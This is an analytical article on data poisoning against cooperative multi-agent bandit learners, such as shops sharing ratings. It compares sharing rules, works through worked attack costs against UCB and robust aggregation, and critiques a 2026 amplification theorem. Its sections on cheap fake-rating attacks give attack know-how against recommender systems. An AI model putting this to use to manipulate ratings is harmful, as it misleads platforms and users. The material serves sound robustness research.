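# Data poisoning in distributed and multi-agent learning: how the effect depends on what learners share

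## Learners that share observations, and an adversary with a budget

Data poisoning is the deliberate alteration of the data a computer system learns from. An attacker may write fake reviews, send clicks from a bot or mislabel a few images. Much of the research studies the effect on a single learner, but many systems now learn together. Recommendation services compare results across countries and phones train a common keyboard model, so a corrupted observation at one learner can affect the rest. How far the effect spreads may depend on what the learners share. Shi (2026), in *Communication-Corruption Coupling and Verification in Cooperative Multi-Objective Bandits*, claims that N learners sharing every raw observation can suffer up to N times as much damage as learners sharing only totals or recommendations.

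Judging such a claim requires a precise model of learning, a measure of loss and a limit on what the adversary can do. Researchers in this area mostly use the multi-armed bandit, a long-established model of learning by trial and error.

### Shops that test the same products

Suppose that N online shops sell the same K products. Each shop serves T customers in turn and recommends one product to each, which the customer rates between 0 and 1. Every product has a true average rating, which the shops don't know and can learn about only by recommending the product and observing the ratings. *Multi-Agent Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Corruptions* (Ghaffari, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes nearly this case as motivation. Platform operators recommend products, users rate them, and merchants plant fake ratings to promote their own products or hurt a competitor's.

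In bandit terms, a product is an arm, a recommendation is a pull of that arm, and the rating is the reward. Each shop is an agent, or learner. N, K and T keep their earlier meanings, and Γ (gamma) is the amount of corruption. Some papers use other letters for the number of agents (Ghaffari and colleagues write L, others write V), and most papers write C for corruption.

A shop that always recommends whatever has the best average so far can get stuck, because a good product may have met two grumpy customers at the start. So the shop has to explore, which means recommending products that do not currently look best in order to learn about them. The upper-confidence-bound rule (UCB) settles how much. For each product the shop computes an index and recommends the product with the highest one:

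index = average rating so far + √( ln(2KT/δ) / (2n) )

Here n is the number of ratings the product already has, and δ is the accepted probability that at least one error margin fails. The square root is a bonus that shrinks as a product collects ratings. With ten products, 10,000 customers and δ = 0.05, it is 0.87 after ten ratings and 0.09 after a thousand, so a product with few ratings can be tried again despite a low average, while one with many is judged almost entirely on its average.

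Regret is the reward a shop loses by not always recommending the best product, computed from the true averages. If the best product averages 0.8 and another averages 0.6, the gap Δ is 0.2, and each recommendation of the weaker product adds 0.2 to the regret. UCB stops recommending the weaker product once that product's bonus drops below half the gap. With the numbers above, this takes about 760 ratings and adds about 152 to the regret, compared with 2,000 for a shop that recommends the weaker product to everybody. In general, each inferior product adds regret on the order of (log T)/Δ, which grows very slowly with the number of customers.

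Individual regret is the loss of one shop, and team regret is the sum of the losses of all N shops. A bound of Γ/N on every shop and a bound of Γ on the team can therefore describe the same loss. Shops benefit from sharing because each one needs fewer tests. If twenty shops pool their ratings, they need roughly 760 tests of the weaker product in total, or 38 each, while separate shops would need 760 each.

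### What the adversary may change

The corruption budget Γ limits the total size of all changes to the ratings, over all shops and all customers:

Σ (over shops) Σ (over customers) | observed rating − true rating | ≤ Γ

Changing a rating from 0.9 to 0.1 uses 0.8 of the adversary's budget, so a budget of 50 allows about sixty such changes, or 500 changes of 0.1. The shop's regret still depends on the true ratings, because a fake complaint does not make a product worse.

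Some papers count the budget differently. In the older model, the adversary prepares a change for every product before the shop picks one, and the largest of these changes counts against the budget for that round, whichever product the shop recommends. *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (2018) noted this difference from its own model, in which the attacker acts after the learner chooses. Recent papers, including *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (2026), call an adversary weak if it must commit in advance and strong if it sees the choice first, as Shi's does. The strong adversary seems to fit fake reviews better because, as *Robust Thompson Sampling Algorithms Against Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2024) notes, a malicious user sees the recommendation before deciding what to post.

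A separate matter is where in the network the adversary can act, and the literature has three answers.

An adversary with a total budget can change any rating at any shop, as long as the changes sum to no more than Γ. Shi's theorems and those of Ghaffari and colleagues assume this adversary. With a budget of 50, it could change the ratings at each of twenty shops by a total of 2.5, leaving no shop with clean data.

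*Robust Decentralized Multi-armed Bandits* (Hu, Wang and Chen, 2026) also studies an adversary confined to a fraction of the agents. Each agent communicates with its neighbours on a network, and the adversary can corrupt the rewards of at most a fraction β of any agent's neighbours. If β is 5 per cent and all twenty shops talk to each other, at least nineteen of them have honest data. The shops can then use robust aggregation, which combines their reports so that a minority of extreme ones has little influence, for instance by taking the median or by dropping the highest and lowest reports before averaging (a trimmed mean). Robust aggregation is much less effective against changes spread thinly over all the shops, because then no majority has clean data.

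A Byzantine agent is a dishonest participant. Under the two adversaries above, a shop with fake ratings in its records still reports those records faithfully. A Byzantine shop may send anything, including different messages to different neighbours, and may lie about both the number of its ratings and their values. Hu and colleagues liken this to an unlimited corruption budget. The number of such agents limits the damage, and they assume that fewer than half of any honest agent's neighbours are Byzantine and that the algorithm is given an upper bound on the fraction. Their Byzantine results count only the honest agents' regret, so they do not measure quite the same thing as the corruption results.

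### What a shop passes on

Shi specifies three sharing rules by the message that each agent broadcasts at the end of a round.

Under raw-sample sharing, the shop sends the product, the rating it observed, and a mark showing whether the rating is verified. The adversary cannot alter a verified observation, but the team can verify only a limited number of them (a shop could do so by telephoning the buyer). Every recipient adds every rating it receives to its own records at full weight and computes its own averages.

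Under summary sharing, each shop sends a running count of how often it has recommended each product and a running sum of the ratings it observed, with a separate count and sum for verified ratings. All shops add up the same totals, so they work from the same pooled average of everyone's observations. The shops in this case send totals after every customer, but learners can share less often. Ghaffari and colleagues have their agents broadcast reward totals only at the end of long blocks of rounds, together with the probabilities with which they chose each arm.

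In recommendation-only sharing, a shop sends the name of one product and no ratings. Shi lets the shop attach a certificate, which is a confidence range for the product's value computed only from verified ratings.

Each rule has a rough counterpart in federated learning, where many clients (phones, hospitals, banks) train a common model under the direction of a server.

| Sharing rule | Message in the bandit | Counterpart in federated learning |
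|---|---|---|
| Raw-sample sharing | every product–rating pair | clients pool their training data |
| Summary sharing | a count and a sum per product | clients send gradients, model updates or totals |
| Recommendation-only sharing | the name of one product | clients send predictions on a common set of inputs |

The match is inexact in several places. Federated learning is designed to avoid pooling data, so the top row describes the alternative to it more than a variety of it. Predictions on common inputs usually contain more information than a name, since a client may send a probability for every possible label.

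The middle row needs the most care. A count and a sum are a sufficient statistic for an average because they contain everything in the ratings that bears on it, and anyone can add them to other counts and sums later. A gradient describes how much, and in which direction, a small change in each of the model's weights would change its error on the client's data. For a neural network, it is not a sufficient statistic, because it holds only for the weights at which the client computed it, and the server cannot use it to work out what the same data would have implied at other weights. For linear regression, however, the server can reconstruct the gradient at any weights from a fixed set of totals. A fake rating shifts a sum by at most 1, whereas one poisoned training example can produce a very large gradient unless somebody caps it, and its effect on the weights then alters every later gradient.

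Bandit agents also choose what to observe. A shop misled about a product stops recommending it, and so stops collecting the ratings that would correct the mistake. A federated client, by contrast, typically already has its data. For these reasons, theorems about sharing in bandits are only a guide to what might happen in federated learning, which needs its own proofs.

### One shop alone against the budget

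Some loss is unavoidable even without sharing. Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, give the simplest case. A shop has two products, one that always earns a 1 and one that always earns a 0, and the adversary makes them look identical for the first Γ customers, say by turning every 1 into a 0. The shop can only guess which is better, so on average it guesses wrong half the time and loses Γ/2. Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019), in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, reach the same order of loss with an adversary who swaps the two products' ratings at random, and they add that the loss remains even if the shop knows the adversary's budget.

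In the team version of the example, the adversary falsifies the ratings of the first Γ/N customers at each of the N shops. During that time the shops cannot tell the products apart from any rating in the network, so exchanging messages cannot help, and the team loses Γ/2 in total. Every sharing rule therefore has an additive loss of at least order Γ, unless the shops have verified observations.

Work on the single-learner problem has largely been about getting the loss down to that floor. Lykouris and colleagues introduced the model with click fraud and fake reviews in mind. They observed that UCB and similar algorithms base most of their decisions on a short early phase, so a few well-placed fakes can permanently rule out the best product. If the shop knows Γ, it can widen each product's error margin by Γ/n, the most that fakes could have moved an average of n ratings. An inferior product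 then needs about Γ/Δ extra trials before the margin is small enough to rule it out. Each trial loses Δ, so the extra loss is about Γ per product and KΓ in all. The shop takes this loss whether or not anyone is cheating.

When Γ is unknown, Lykouris and colleagues run about log T copies of an elimination rule in parallel, choosing each successive copy half as often as the one before. A copy that the shop consults one time in a thousand receives only about a thousandth of the fakes. It learns slowly but reliably, and when it rules out a product, the faster copies must drop that product too. Corruption multiplies the ordinary loss from learning, giving a total of order KΓ × Σ(1/Δ), ignoring logarithms. (This line of work uses the older count for Γ, the largest prepared change per round.) With ten products, nine of them 0.2 below the best, this is about 450Γ before constants.

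Gupta and colleagues replaced the multiplication with an addition. Their algorithm, BARBAR ("Bandit Algorithm with Robustness: Bad Arms get Recourse"), never permanently drops a product. It works in blocks of rounds called epochs, each about four times as long as the last. At the start of an epoch, the shop estimates every product's gap using only data from the preceding epoch, and recommends each product about 1/(estimated gap)² times, up to a cap. Products that look bad still get a few trials, so a product can recover after fakes have made it look bad.

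Random recommendations and forgetting keep the damage bounded. Suppose an epoch has 10,000 customers and the shop randomly recommends a poor-looking product to about 100 of them. If an adversary must commit in advance and falsifies that product's rating for 500 customers, only about five of the fakes will hit real trials, moving the product's average by 0.05. Forgetting limits how long the fakes matter. In the proof, the error left over from a burst of fakes shrinks eightfold with every epoch while the epochs grow only fourfold, so the extra loss halves each time and adds up to a constant multiple of the burst for each product. The total loss is of order KΓ plus the ordinary loss from learning. In the example, the Γ term is 10Γ instead of 450Γ.

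That left a factor of K between BARBAR's loss and the lower bound, and Gupta and colleagues showed that their algorithm can actually lose that much. An adversary who makes the best product look worthless for one epoch makes all K products look equal. In the next epoch, which is now K times as long, the shop tests each product about Γ times. *A Near-optimal, Scalable and Corruption-tolerant Framework for Stochastic Bandits* (Hu and Chen, 2025) removed the factor by fixing the epoch lengths beforehand, so that fakes cannot lengthen them, and by giving all spare recommendations to the product that led in the previous epoch. The resulting loss is of order Γ plus Σ(log²T/Δ), up to terms that do not grow with T. Ghaffari and colleagues had removed the same factor a little earlier, but with a weaker second term.

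*Tsallis-INF* (Zimmert and Seldin, 2018; journal version 2021) keeps a probability for each product and recomputes all of them after every rating by solving a small optimisation problem, without eliminating products or estimating gaps. The shop ends up recommending a product with gap Δ to customer t with a probability of about 1/(Δ²t). In the paper's bound, the corruption appears only under a square root, as √(Γ × Σ(log T/Δ)). *Improved Analysis of the Tsallis-INF Algorithm in Stochastically Constrained Adversarial Bandits* (Masoudian and Seldin, 2021) later tightened the logarithm.

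The square root of Γ in Zimmert and Seldin's bound does not beat the floor, because they measure regret on the corrupted ratings, where a rule can offset some of its losses on honest customers with gains on fake ones. Hu and Chen note that converting the bound to honest ratings can add a term of order Γ, which brings it back to the floor with a slightly better logarithm than their own. Zimmert and Seldin's proof also requires a unique best product. They suspected that this condition was an artefact of the proof, and Hu and Chen list a 2024 algorithm by Jin and colleagues that does not need it.

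The single-learner problem is therefore close to solved against a weak adversary. A strong adversary can do more damage with the same budget because it sees the learner's choice before corrupting the data, so randomising no longer hides that choice. In the BARBAR example, an adversary who waits to see which product the shop recommends needs five fakes, while the weak adversary needed 500. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*, prove that a strong adversary can force a loss of order KΓ on any algorithm, even one that knows Γ, and that widening the error margins keeps the loss to this order. The factor of K that others worked to remove is therefore unavoidable against a strong adversary.

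The shop is more vulnerable when it does not know Γ. A rule with low regret on honest data seldom recommends a product that looks poor. If that product is actually the best, a strong adversary has to falsify only those few ratings to keep it looking poor forever. The budget needed is of the same order as the rule's regret on honest data, so the better a rule performs without an adversary, the smaller the budget needed to ruin it. Wang and colleagues give an algorithm for this case with a loss of order √(KT) + KΓ², up to logarithms, so a budget of order √T can already mean a loss proportional to T. *A Jointly Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Heteroskedastic Generalized Linear Bandits* (2026) confirms the same barrier for a broader class of problems, and notes that a known upper limit on the corruption is enough to restore the guarantee, though the guarantee is weaker if the limit is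 too generous. Shi's learners face a strong adversary and use the corruption level to set their error margins, so the theorem assumes that they know it.

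## What arithmetic shows about each sharing rule

Leaving chance out at first makes the sharing rules easier to compare. Suppose ten shops have each recommended the better of two products to 100 customers, and every customer honestly rates it 0.6. The rival product has an average rating of 0.5, and the adversary doesn't change its ratings. Each shop favours the product with the higher average, so the adversary has to bring the better product's average below 0.5.

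Under raw-sample sharing, every shop holds all 1,000 ratings, which add up to 600. Under summary sharing, each shop sends a count of 100 and a sum of 60, and the totals are again 1,000 and 600. Adding the ten subtotals gives the same answer as adding the thousand ratings, whether or not some are fake. The average falls below 0.5 once the sum falls below 500, which takes just over 100 units of corruption. To achieve this, the adversary could take slightly more than 0.1 off every rating or turn 167 ratings into zeros.

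Raw-sample sharing creates ten copies of this average, one at each shop, and every fake enters all ten, which is why Shi's measure of effective corruption counts it ten times. But each copy contains ten times as many ratings as a shop would have on its own, so a fake moves it only a tenth as far. All ten copies cross 0.5 at the same point, just over 100 units.

An isolated shop has only its own 100 ratings, so an adversary can mislead it with just over 10 units. Misleading all ten isolated shops takes just over 100 units, the same as misleading the pool. With 50 units, the adversary can mislead four isolated shops, each of which then loses 0.1 per customer. The same 50 units spent on the pool only lower its average to 0.55, and every shop still chooses correctly. Pooling therefore protects all ten shops until the budget exceeds 100 units, when the adversary can mislead all of them at once.

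### Votes, medians and the placement of fakes

Suppose each shop sends only the name of the product its own ratings favor, and the team follows the majority. The adversary needs six votes, because five give a tie. Each vote takes just over 10 units, so the total is just over 60, which is less than the pooled ratings can withstand. A vote doesn't show how narrowly the shop preferred that product, so an adversary who knows this will shift six shops' ratings just enough to change their votes.

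The vote does much better when the adversary can reach only one shop. Ratings cannot go below zero, so the adversary can remove at most 60 units of rating there, and the team still votes nine to one for the better product. The pool also still favors the better product, with an average of 0.54. It would not if ratings had no lower limit, because removing 100 units at one shop would then have the same effect as removing them anywhere else.

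Robust aggregation works on the ten separate averages. The median of ten numbers is the midpoint of the fifth and sixth. If the adversary uses 240 units to turn every rating at four shops into a zero, the fifth and sixth averages stay at 0.6, and so does the median, while the pooled average falls to 0.36. A trimmed mean that drops the two highest and two lowest averages is also unaffected by anything that happens at two shops. But both do worse than the plain pool when the fake ratings are spread thinly across shops. Just over 60 units, divided among six shops, bring the median below 0.5. The trimmed mean takes just over 80, because the adversary also has to lower two averages that the trimming discards.

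| What the decision rests on | Least corruption that reverses it | Cheapest placement | If the adversary reaches only one shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled raw ratings | just over 100 | any, across two or more shops | right; average at least 0.54 |
| Pooled counts and sums | just over 100 | any, across two or more shops | right; average at least 0.54 |
| One isolated shop's ratings | just over 10 | all at that shop | that shop is wrong |
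| Ten isolated shops, all misled | just over 100 | just over 10 at each | nine shops are right |
| Majority of recommendations | just over 60 | just over 10 at each of six | right, by nine votes to one |
| Median of ten averages | just over 60 | just over 10 at each of six | right; median still 0.6 |
| Trimmed mean (two dropped at each end) | just over 80 | just over 10 at each of eight | right; trimmed mean still 0.6 |

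No sharing rule is best in every column. The safest one depends on whether the adversary can reach all the shops or only a few, not just on the size of its budget.

The vote and the median also look more robust when every shop has the same number of ratings. Suppose instead that six shops have 20 ratings each and the other four have 220 each, still 1,000 in total. Misleading a small shop now takes just over 2 units, so just over 12 units can change the majority and the median, while the pool still takes just over 100. Equal votes give the small shops more influence than their data justify. Trimmed-mean algorithms such as that of Hu and colleagues therefore compare the agents' trial counts before comparing their averages.

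The thresholds are less sharp when ratings vary by chance, especially for isolated shops. If each customer has a 60 per cent chance of giving a 1 and otherwise gives a 0, the average of 100 ratings falls below 0.5 about 2 per cent of the time with no adversary. For 1,000 ratings, this practically never happens. An adversary who attacks shops one at a time can wait for a shop whose average is low by chance, then push it below the threshold with few poisoned ratings.

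The example also lets the adversary rewrite genuine ratings. Zeng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection*, consider this unrealistic for a recommendation platform, where an attacker can register fake accounts but cannot edit real customers' ratings. An attacker who can only add ratings needs more than 20 zeros to mislead one isolated shop and more than 200 to mislead the pool. Both numbers are higher than when the attacker can rewrite ratings, but the ratio between them is the same.

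### Why a pool of UCB learners is cheaper to attack

So far the shops have had a fixed set of ratings. A shop that is still learning chooses how many ratings to collect for each product, and this lets the attacker achieve the same effect with less poisoning when the shops pool their ratings.

*Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* describes the attack. The attacker wants a learner that uses UCB to recommend the worse product nearly always. Whenever the learner tries the better product, the attacker lowers that rating just enough to keep the product's average a margin d below the worse product's. The attacker leaves the worse product's ratings alone. Raising them would also work, but it would require changing ratings in nearly every round instead of only in the rare rounds when the learner tries the better product. In one simulation of ten million rounds, the attacked learner chose the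 worse product in all but two rounds. Without the attack, it chose that product 156 times.

A common version of UCB, with a somewhat larger bonus than the one given earlier, uses the index

average so far + √( 2 ln t / n )

where t is the current round and n is as before. The better product's average is stuck at d below the rival's, so the learner tries it again only while its bonus is larger than d. That stops after about 2 ln T / d² trials. To hold the average d below the rival's, the attacker must lower these ratings by the gap plus d on average, which gives

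cost per learner ≈ (gap + d) × 2 ln T / d²

With a gap of 0.1, a margin of 0.1 and 10,000 customers, a learner tries the better product about 1,840 times. The attacker uses about 0.2 units each time, or about 370 in total. Against ten isolated learners, it uses ten times as much, about 3,700 units. If the ten pool their ratings, they act like one learner with 100,000 customers. The logarithm of the number of customers grows only from 9.2 to 11.5, so the pool tries the better product about 2,300 times and the attacker uses about 460 units.

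The pool needs fewer trials, so it learns faster, but it is also easier to attack because the adversary has fewer ratings to falsify. In the earlier example, each shop had 100 ratings whether it shared or not, so sharing did not reduce the number the adversary had to falsify.

The difference is even larger in damage per unit of corruption. The ten isolated learners lose about 8,200 in total, or 2.2 per unit, while the pooled learners lose about 9,800, or 21 per unit. This ratio is close to the tenfold amplification that Shi claims for ten learners sharing raw samples. But the calculation uses only the pooled count and average, so it applies equally to learners who share only counts and sums. It also assumes plain UCB, which makes no allowance for corruption, whereas Shi's learners do.

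These figures are rough upper estimates because they ignore the rival's own bonus, which also helps keep the learner away from the better product. Including it lowers them to about 175 for an isolated learner and about 350 for the pool, so the saving is about fivefold instead of eightfold. The omission matters more for isolated learners because each has fewer ratings of the rival and therefore a larger bonus on it.

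The estimates also leave out noise. In *Adversarial Attacks on Cooperative Multi-agent Bandits*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2023) prove a bound for learners that pool every reward. Its main term is the formula above when their exploration setting is 4. A second term, which allows for unlucky draws, adds as much as 540 units with two products, ratings between 0 and 1 and a 5 per cent chance of failure. That is more than the main term. An attacker has to allow for this once against a pool but ten times against ten isolated learners, so attacking the pool still takes less. Their version of UCB also uses the logarithm of the number of rounds, not of the number of pooled ratings, so attacking a pool of any size requires about as many units as attacking a single learner, here 370.

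An attacker could use fewer than 370 units by creating a larger margin. If the attacker turns every rating of the better product into a zero, the margin is 0.5 and the learner gives up on that product after about 74 trials. This takes about 44 units per learner, or 440 for ten isolated learners, compared with 55 for the pool, so the ratio is again eight.

If rewards had no limits, an attacker could mislead even an isolated learner with very little corruption. *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits* (Zuo, 2020) describes an attacker who knows T in advance and makes one very large change to the reward from each unwanted arm, the first time the learner tries it. In the example, lowering a single rating by about 4.4 would be enough, and the necessary change grows only with the square root of log T. Ratings on a scale from 0 to 1 can't be lowered that far.

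For bounded ratings, Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2021) prove in *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification* that an attacker cannot defeat UCB with less than order log T of corruption. Even when an adversary invents the ratings, UCB eventually tries every product at least log(T/2) times, so a budget much smaller than log T is spread over too many trials to keep a good product's average rating low. An attacker needs a separate budget of this order for each isolated learner but only one for a pool. The result describes how the required budget grows with T and is little guide to the exact figures above. With two products, the guarantee begins only at about 13,000 rounds, when it ensures just nine trials of each.

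Zuo, Zhang and colleagues also show that the attacker can mislead the whole pool by altering only one agent's rewards, without increasing the total change. This works because the agents see the same pooled data and choose the same arm. However, their proof allows changes of any size. In a round where ten agents try the better product, the attacked agent's reward has to offset nine honest ones, and a rating between 0 and 1 cannot do that if the gap is large enough. In the example, the pooled average would fall only to 0.54. An attacker restricted to valid ratings needs access to more of the shops.

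This reduction in the attacker's effort also disappears if someone in the pool keeps testing the better product. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues give a case with two agents, where the first can choose among three arms and the second only between the best two. The attacker wants the first agent to settle on the third arm. Because the second agent can't choose that arm, it keeps sampling the good ones and sharing honest results. The attacker has to counter those results for as long as the system runs, so its total effort is proportional to T. A shop that doesn't stock the promoted product would protect its partners in the same way, but only if they use its ratings.

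Zeng and colleagues prove that an attacker who can only add fake ratings can still mislead a single UCB learner with a number of fakes that grows only as log T, provided that the lowest permitted rating is far enough below the promoted product's average. They tested the attack on ten films from MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings, over a million real and fake records. UCB chose the least popular film 99.68 per cent of the time, compared with 0.02 per cent when the same number of fakes were added at random times. The attacker therefore has to know, at least roughly, how many ratings the learner has collected, which is easier to find out if a pool broadcasts its counts.

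### Ratings that count more than once

Everything above assumes that each rating enters a pooled average once. When shops forward messages, this assumption can fail even if every shop is honest. If the messages carry no identifier, a shop that receives the same 100 ratings directly and through four neighbours may count them five times.

Suppose this happens to one shop's ratings while the other 900 count once. The average is now taken over 1,400 apparent ratings, 500 of them from that shop, so its weight rises from 10 per cent to about 36 per cent. Each unit of corruption there lowers the total by 5. To reverse the team's decision, the total must fall from 840 to below 700, which takes just over 28 units of corruption instead of just over 100. The shop's ratings can fall by at most 60 units, so an adversary confined to this shop can now reverse the decision.

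If every rating counts five times, the average does not change and the threshold is again just over 100. Repetition amplifies an attack on an average only when some ratings are repeated more than others. Equal repetition still somewhat harms a UCB learner, because the apparent count is five times too high, which shrinks the exploration bonus by a factor of √5, or about 2.2. The learner then stops exploring too early and is more likely to stay with a mistake.

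Labels prevent most of this duplication. If each rating carries its shop's name and a serial number, the recipient can discard copies, and if each running total carries a name and a date, the recipient can replace the old total with the new one. The messages that Hu and colleagues' agents forward include the original sender's identifier. Merged totals are harder to handle because, once a relay has added three shops' sums together, nobody downstream can tell whether another sum overlaps with them. Summary sharing can therefore be more prone to duplication than raw-sample sharing, although people usually credit summaries with avoiding it. Labels also work only if relays are honest, since a Byzantine shop could send old ratings under new serial numbers.

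Engineers who combine readings from several sensors have long known about this problem, which some call data incest. *Decentralized Multi-Robot Obstacle Detection and Tracking in a Maritime Scenario* (2026) lists relayed information among the reasons two robots' position estimates may be related in unknown ways, and warns that treating them as independent produces false confidence. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) recommends that robots, where possible, send only the difference between a new measurement and what they expected, which is called the innovation.

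When the overlap is unknown, the usual remedy is covariance intersection, which *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Robust Fusion and Kalman Filtering Under Unknown Correlations* (2016) credits to Julier and Uhlmann. For two estimates of one quantity, with variances v₁ and v₂, the combined variance v is given by

1/v = w/v₁ + (1 − w)/v₂

where w is between 0 and 1. Treating the estimates as independent would mean adding 1/v₁ and 1/v₂ in full. Because the weights here sum to 1, two reports based on 100 ratings each count as 100 together instead of 200. That is exactly right if they describe the same customers and wasteful if they don't. *State Estimation* (2026) makes the same criticism, that the method is pessimistic because it cannot use whatever independent information the sources contain.

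Covariance intersection was designed for honest sources and offers little protection against fakes, because it guarantees a safe margin only if the uncertainty given in each incoming report is correct. The maritime system chooses the weight w that makes the combined uncertainty as small as possible. For a single number, such as a product's average, it therefore keeps the more confident report and ignores the other. A shop that counted 100 ratings five times would appear to have 500 and would override a shop with 400 genuine ratings.

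Recommendations can also be counted twice, though the repetition is harder to see. Hamdi and Krishnamurthy (2013), in *Removal of Data Incest in Multi-agent Social Learning in Social Networks*, give the example of a diner who posts a poor rating of a restaurant. A second diner reads it and, partly influenced by it, posts a poor rating too. The first diner takes this for independent confirmation and posts another. The first opinion has then counted twice, although no one forwarded any data. Hamdi and Krishnamurthy show how a site administrator could remove the repeated influence, but the administrator must know who saw which rating, and exact correction is impossible for some patterns of communication.

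The practical effect of double counting is less clear. *Online Reputation and Polling Systems* (2015) simulated a small company network 1,000 times, with no adversary, and compared naive pooling of opinions with a version that removed the double counting. Removal cut the mean squared error at the three affected positions by 24 to 56 per cent. In experiments with pairs of people who could see each other's answers, *Dynamics of Information Diffusion and Social Sensing* (2014) found that 79 per cent of cases showed patterns of influence that could lead to double counting. That figure does not measure how often people actually erred.

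Copying would undo most of the protection that a vote offers the ten shops. The threshold of 60 units holds when each shop judges the products on its own ratings. If five shops repeat what a sixth recommends, just over 10 units at the sixth shop are enough to change the majority vote.

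## The 2026 theorem that raw sharing multiplies the damage, and whether it holds

In the ten-shop example, sharing raw ratings was as safe as sharing totals. This conflicts with Shi's claim that raw sharing can do N times as much damage to a team, so the proofs need checking.

Shi posted the paper as a preprint on 17 January 2026. There seems to be no corrected or peer-reviewed version, although the paper refers readers to a file whose name mentions ISIT 2026, an information-theory conference. *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Bandits* (2026), which appeared in May, repeats Shi's claim without question in its survey of earlier work. The objections below come from working through Shi's appendices, not from a published critique, and each is short enough to check by hand.

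### Ratings with several parts

Shi's agents receive d numbers for each pull instead of one. A customer might rate a product separately for quality, delivery and price, each between 0 and 1. Every product has d true averages, and a function φ combines them into a single score. φ could be a weighted average or the lowest of the d numbers. If quality and delivery are the only ratings, and a product averages 0.9 for quality and 0.4 for delivery, equal weights give it a score of 0.65, while the lowest-number rule gives it 0.4.

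Raising one of the averages must never lower the function's score, and if no average moves by more than ε, the score must move by at most Lε, where L is a fixed number. L is 1 for weighted averages and for the lowest-number rule. Shi measures team regret in these scores.

Only the largest change to any part of a rating counts against the budget. An adversary who takes 0.1 off each of quality, delivery and price uses 0.1 units, the same as for taking 0.1 off quality alone.

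To choose a product, an agent adds an error margin β to each of the d averages, caps the results at 1 and applies φ. Shi proves that this gives the highest score the product could have if every average is within its margin, because φ never falls when an average rises. The rest of the argument is much the same as for ordinary UCB. The factor of N doesn't depend on ratings having several parts, and the proof of the lower bound uses only one number per rating, so the checks below do too.

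### How the factor of N enters

Shi defines the multiplicity ρ of an observation as the number of averages that include it, counting only averages that agents use to choose arms. Effective corruption weights every change by this number:

Γ_eff = Σ (over agents and rounds) ρ × (size of the change)

Under raw-sample sharing, all N agents add each observation to their own records, so ρ is N and the effective corruption is NΓ. Under summary sharing, Shi treats the pooled average as a single estimator that all agents use, so ρ is 1. Under recommendation-only sharing, ρ is also 1, because only the agent that made an observation sees it. The effective corruption in the last two cases is Γ.

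The next step is a limit on how wrong an average can be. With probability at least 1 − δ, every average of m observations of arm k is within

β = √( ln(2dKNT/δ) / (2m) ) + Γ_eff,k / m

of the truth. The square root allows for chance, and the other term allows for fakes. Γ_eff,k is the part of the effective corruption that falls on arm k.

When all the margins hold, the best arm's index is at least its true score. An agent that picks a different arm has found one with an index at least as high, and an arm's index can exceed its true score by at most 2Lβ. The agent therefore loses at most 2Lβ on that choice. Adding this up over all NT choices gives, apart from constants and logarithms,

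team regret ≤ L × ( √(KNT) + Γ_eff )

The square root is the centralized rate, the usual worst-case loss for one learner that makes all NT choices itself. It appears because the part of the margin that allows for chance shrinks as 1/√m. The part that allows for fakes shrinks as 1/m, so its sum grows only logarithmically.

In one setting that Shi simulates, with 20 agents, 20 arms and 10,000 rounds, √(KNT) is 2,000. If Γ is 1,000 and L is 1, the bound is 22,000 for raw-sample sharing and 3,000 for the other two rules. These are upper bounds, so they don't by themselves show that raw sharing does worse. Shi therefore adds a lower bound, under which an adversary can make a raw-sharing team lose at least order √(KNT) + NΓ.

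Two problems with the upper bound have little to do with N. First, the proof treats the number of observations of an arm as independent of their values, although an agent stops trying an arm when its ratings are poor. *Cooperative Stochastic Multi-agent Multi-armed Bandits Robust to Adversarial Corruptions* (Liu, Li and Li, 2021) lists a closely related difficulty among the obstacles to extending single-learner proofs to teams. This problem is easy to fix here by requiring the margin to hold for every possible number of observations, as Shi does elsewhere for verified ratings.

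The other problem is more serious. The margin depends on how much corruption each arm will have received by the end of the last round, which no agent can know. An agent that knows only the total corruption, Γ, has to allow for that much on every arm, so the corruption term becomes KΓ. Wang and colleagues proved that a strong adversary can force a loss of this order on a single learner, so the smaller term can't be right for agents who know only the total. *Problem-Dependent Regret for Lexicographic Multi-Armed Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (Xue et al.) studies a single learner with several objectives and a known budget, and its bound also includes the budget once per arm. The extra factor of K applies whether agents share raw ratings or totals, so it doesn't affect the comparison between them.

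### Twenty copies of one average

Shi assumes that every message arrives, so, as in the ten-shop example, agents have the same averages at the end of each round whether they share raw ratings or totals. (The summaries keep verified ratings in a separate sum, which the agents have to add back in.) If the agents also use the same margins and break ties in the same way, they pick the same arms in every round whatever the adversary does, and their regret is identical in both cases.

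The factor of N comes from counting these averages differently under the two sharing rules. Under raw-sample sharing, Shi counts one average per agent, even though all N are the same. Under summary sharing, each agent also computes and uses the pooled average, but Shi counts a single "conceptual" estimator. The formal definition in Appendix A does not support this difference. It sums the weights that the N agents give to an observation, and under summary sharing each weight is 1, so ρ is N there too. Counting only different averages would make ρ equal to 1 under both rules.

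The choice matters because effective corruption sets the width of the margin. A fake rating enters each agent's average once, so changes that add up to 20 units can move an average of 1,000 ratings by at most 0.02. In the proof of the margin, Shi counts how many times a rating appears in all the agents' averages together, instead of in this one average. The resulting inequality is true but N times too loose. With 20 agents, the margin allows for a shift of 0.4 under raw sharing and 0.02 under summary sharing, although the average is the same.

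A team that really used the wider margin would do worse. Suppose an inferior product has a gap of 0.2 and the 20 units of corruption fall on its ratings. Leaving chance aside, the agents can rule it out once the margin is below 0.1. That takes about 200 ratings with the narrow margin and about 4,000 with the wide one, so the team loses 800 instead of 40. But the agents could avoid this loss by correcting one number in their program, without changing what they share. The wider margin may also explain why regret rises about N times as steeply with Γ under raw sharing in Shi's simulations, since identical averages with identical margins would produce identical results.

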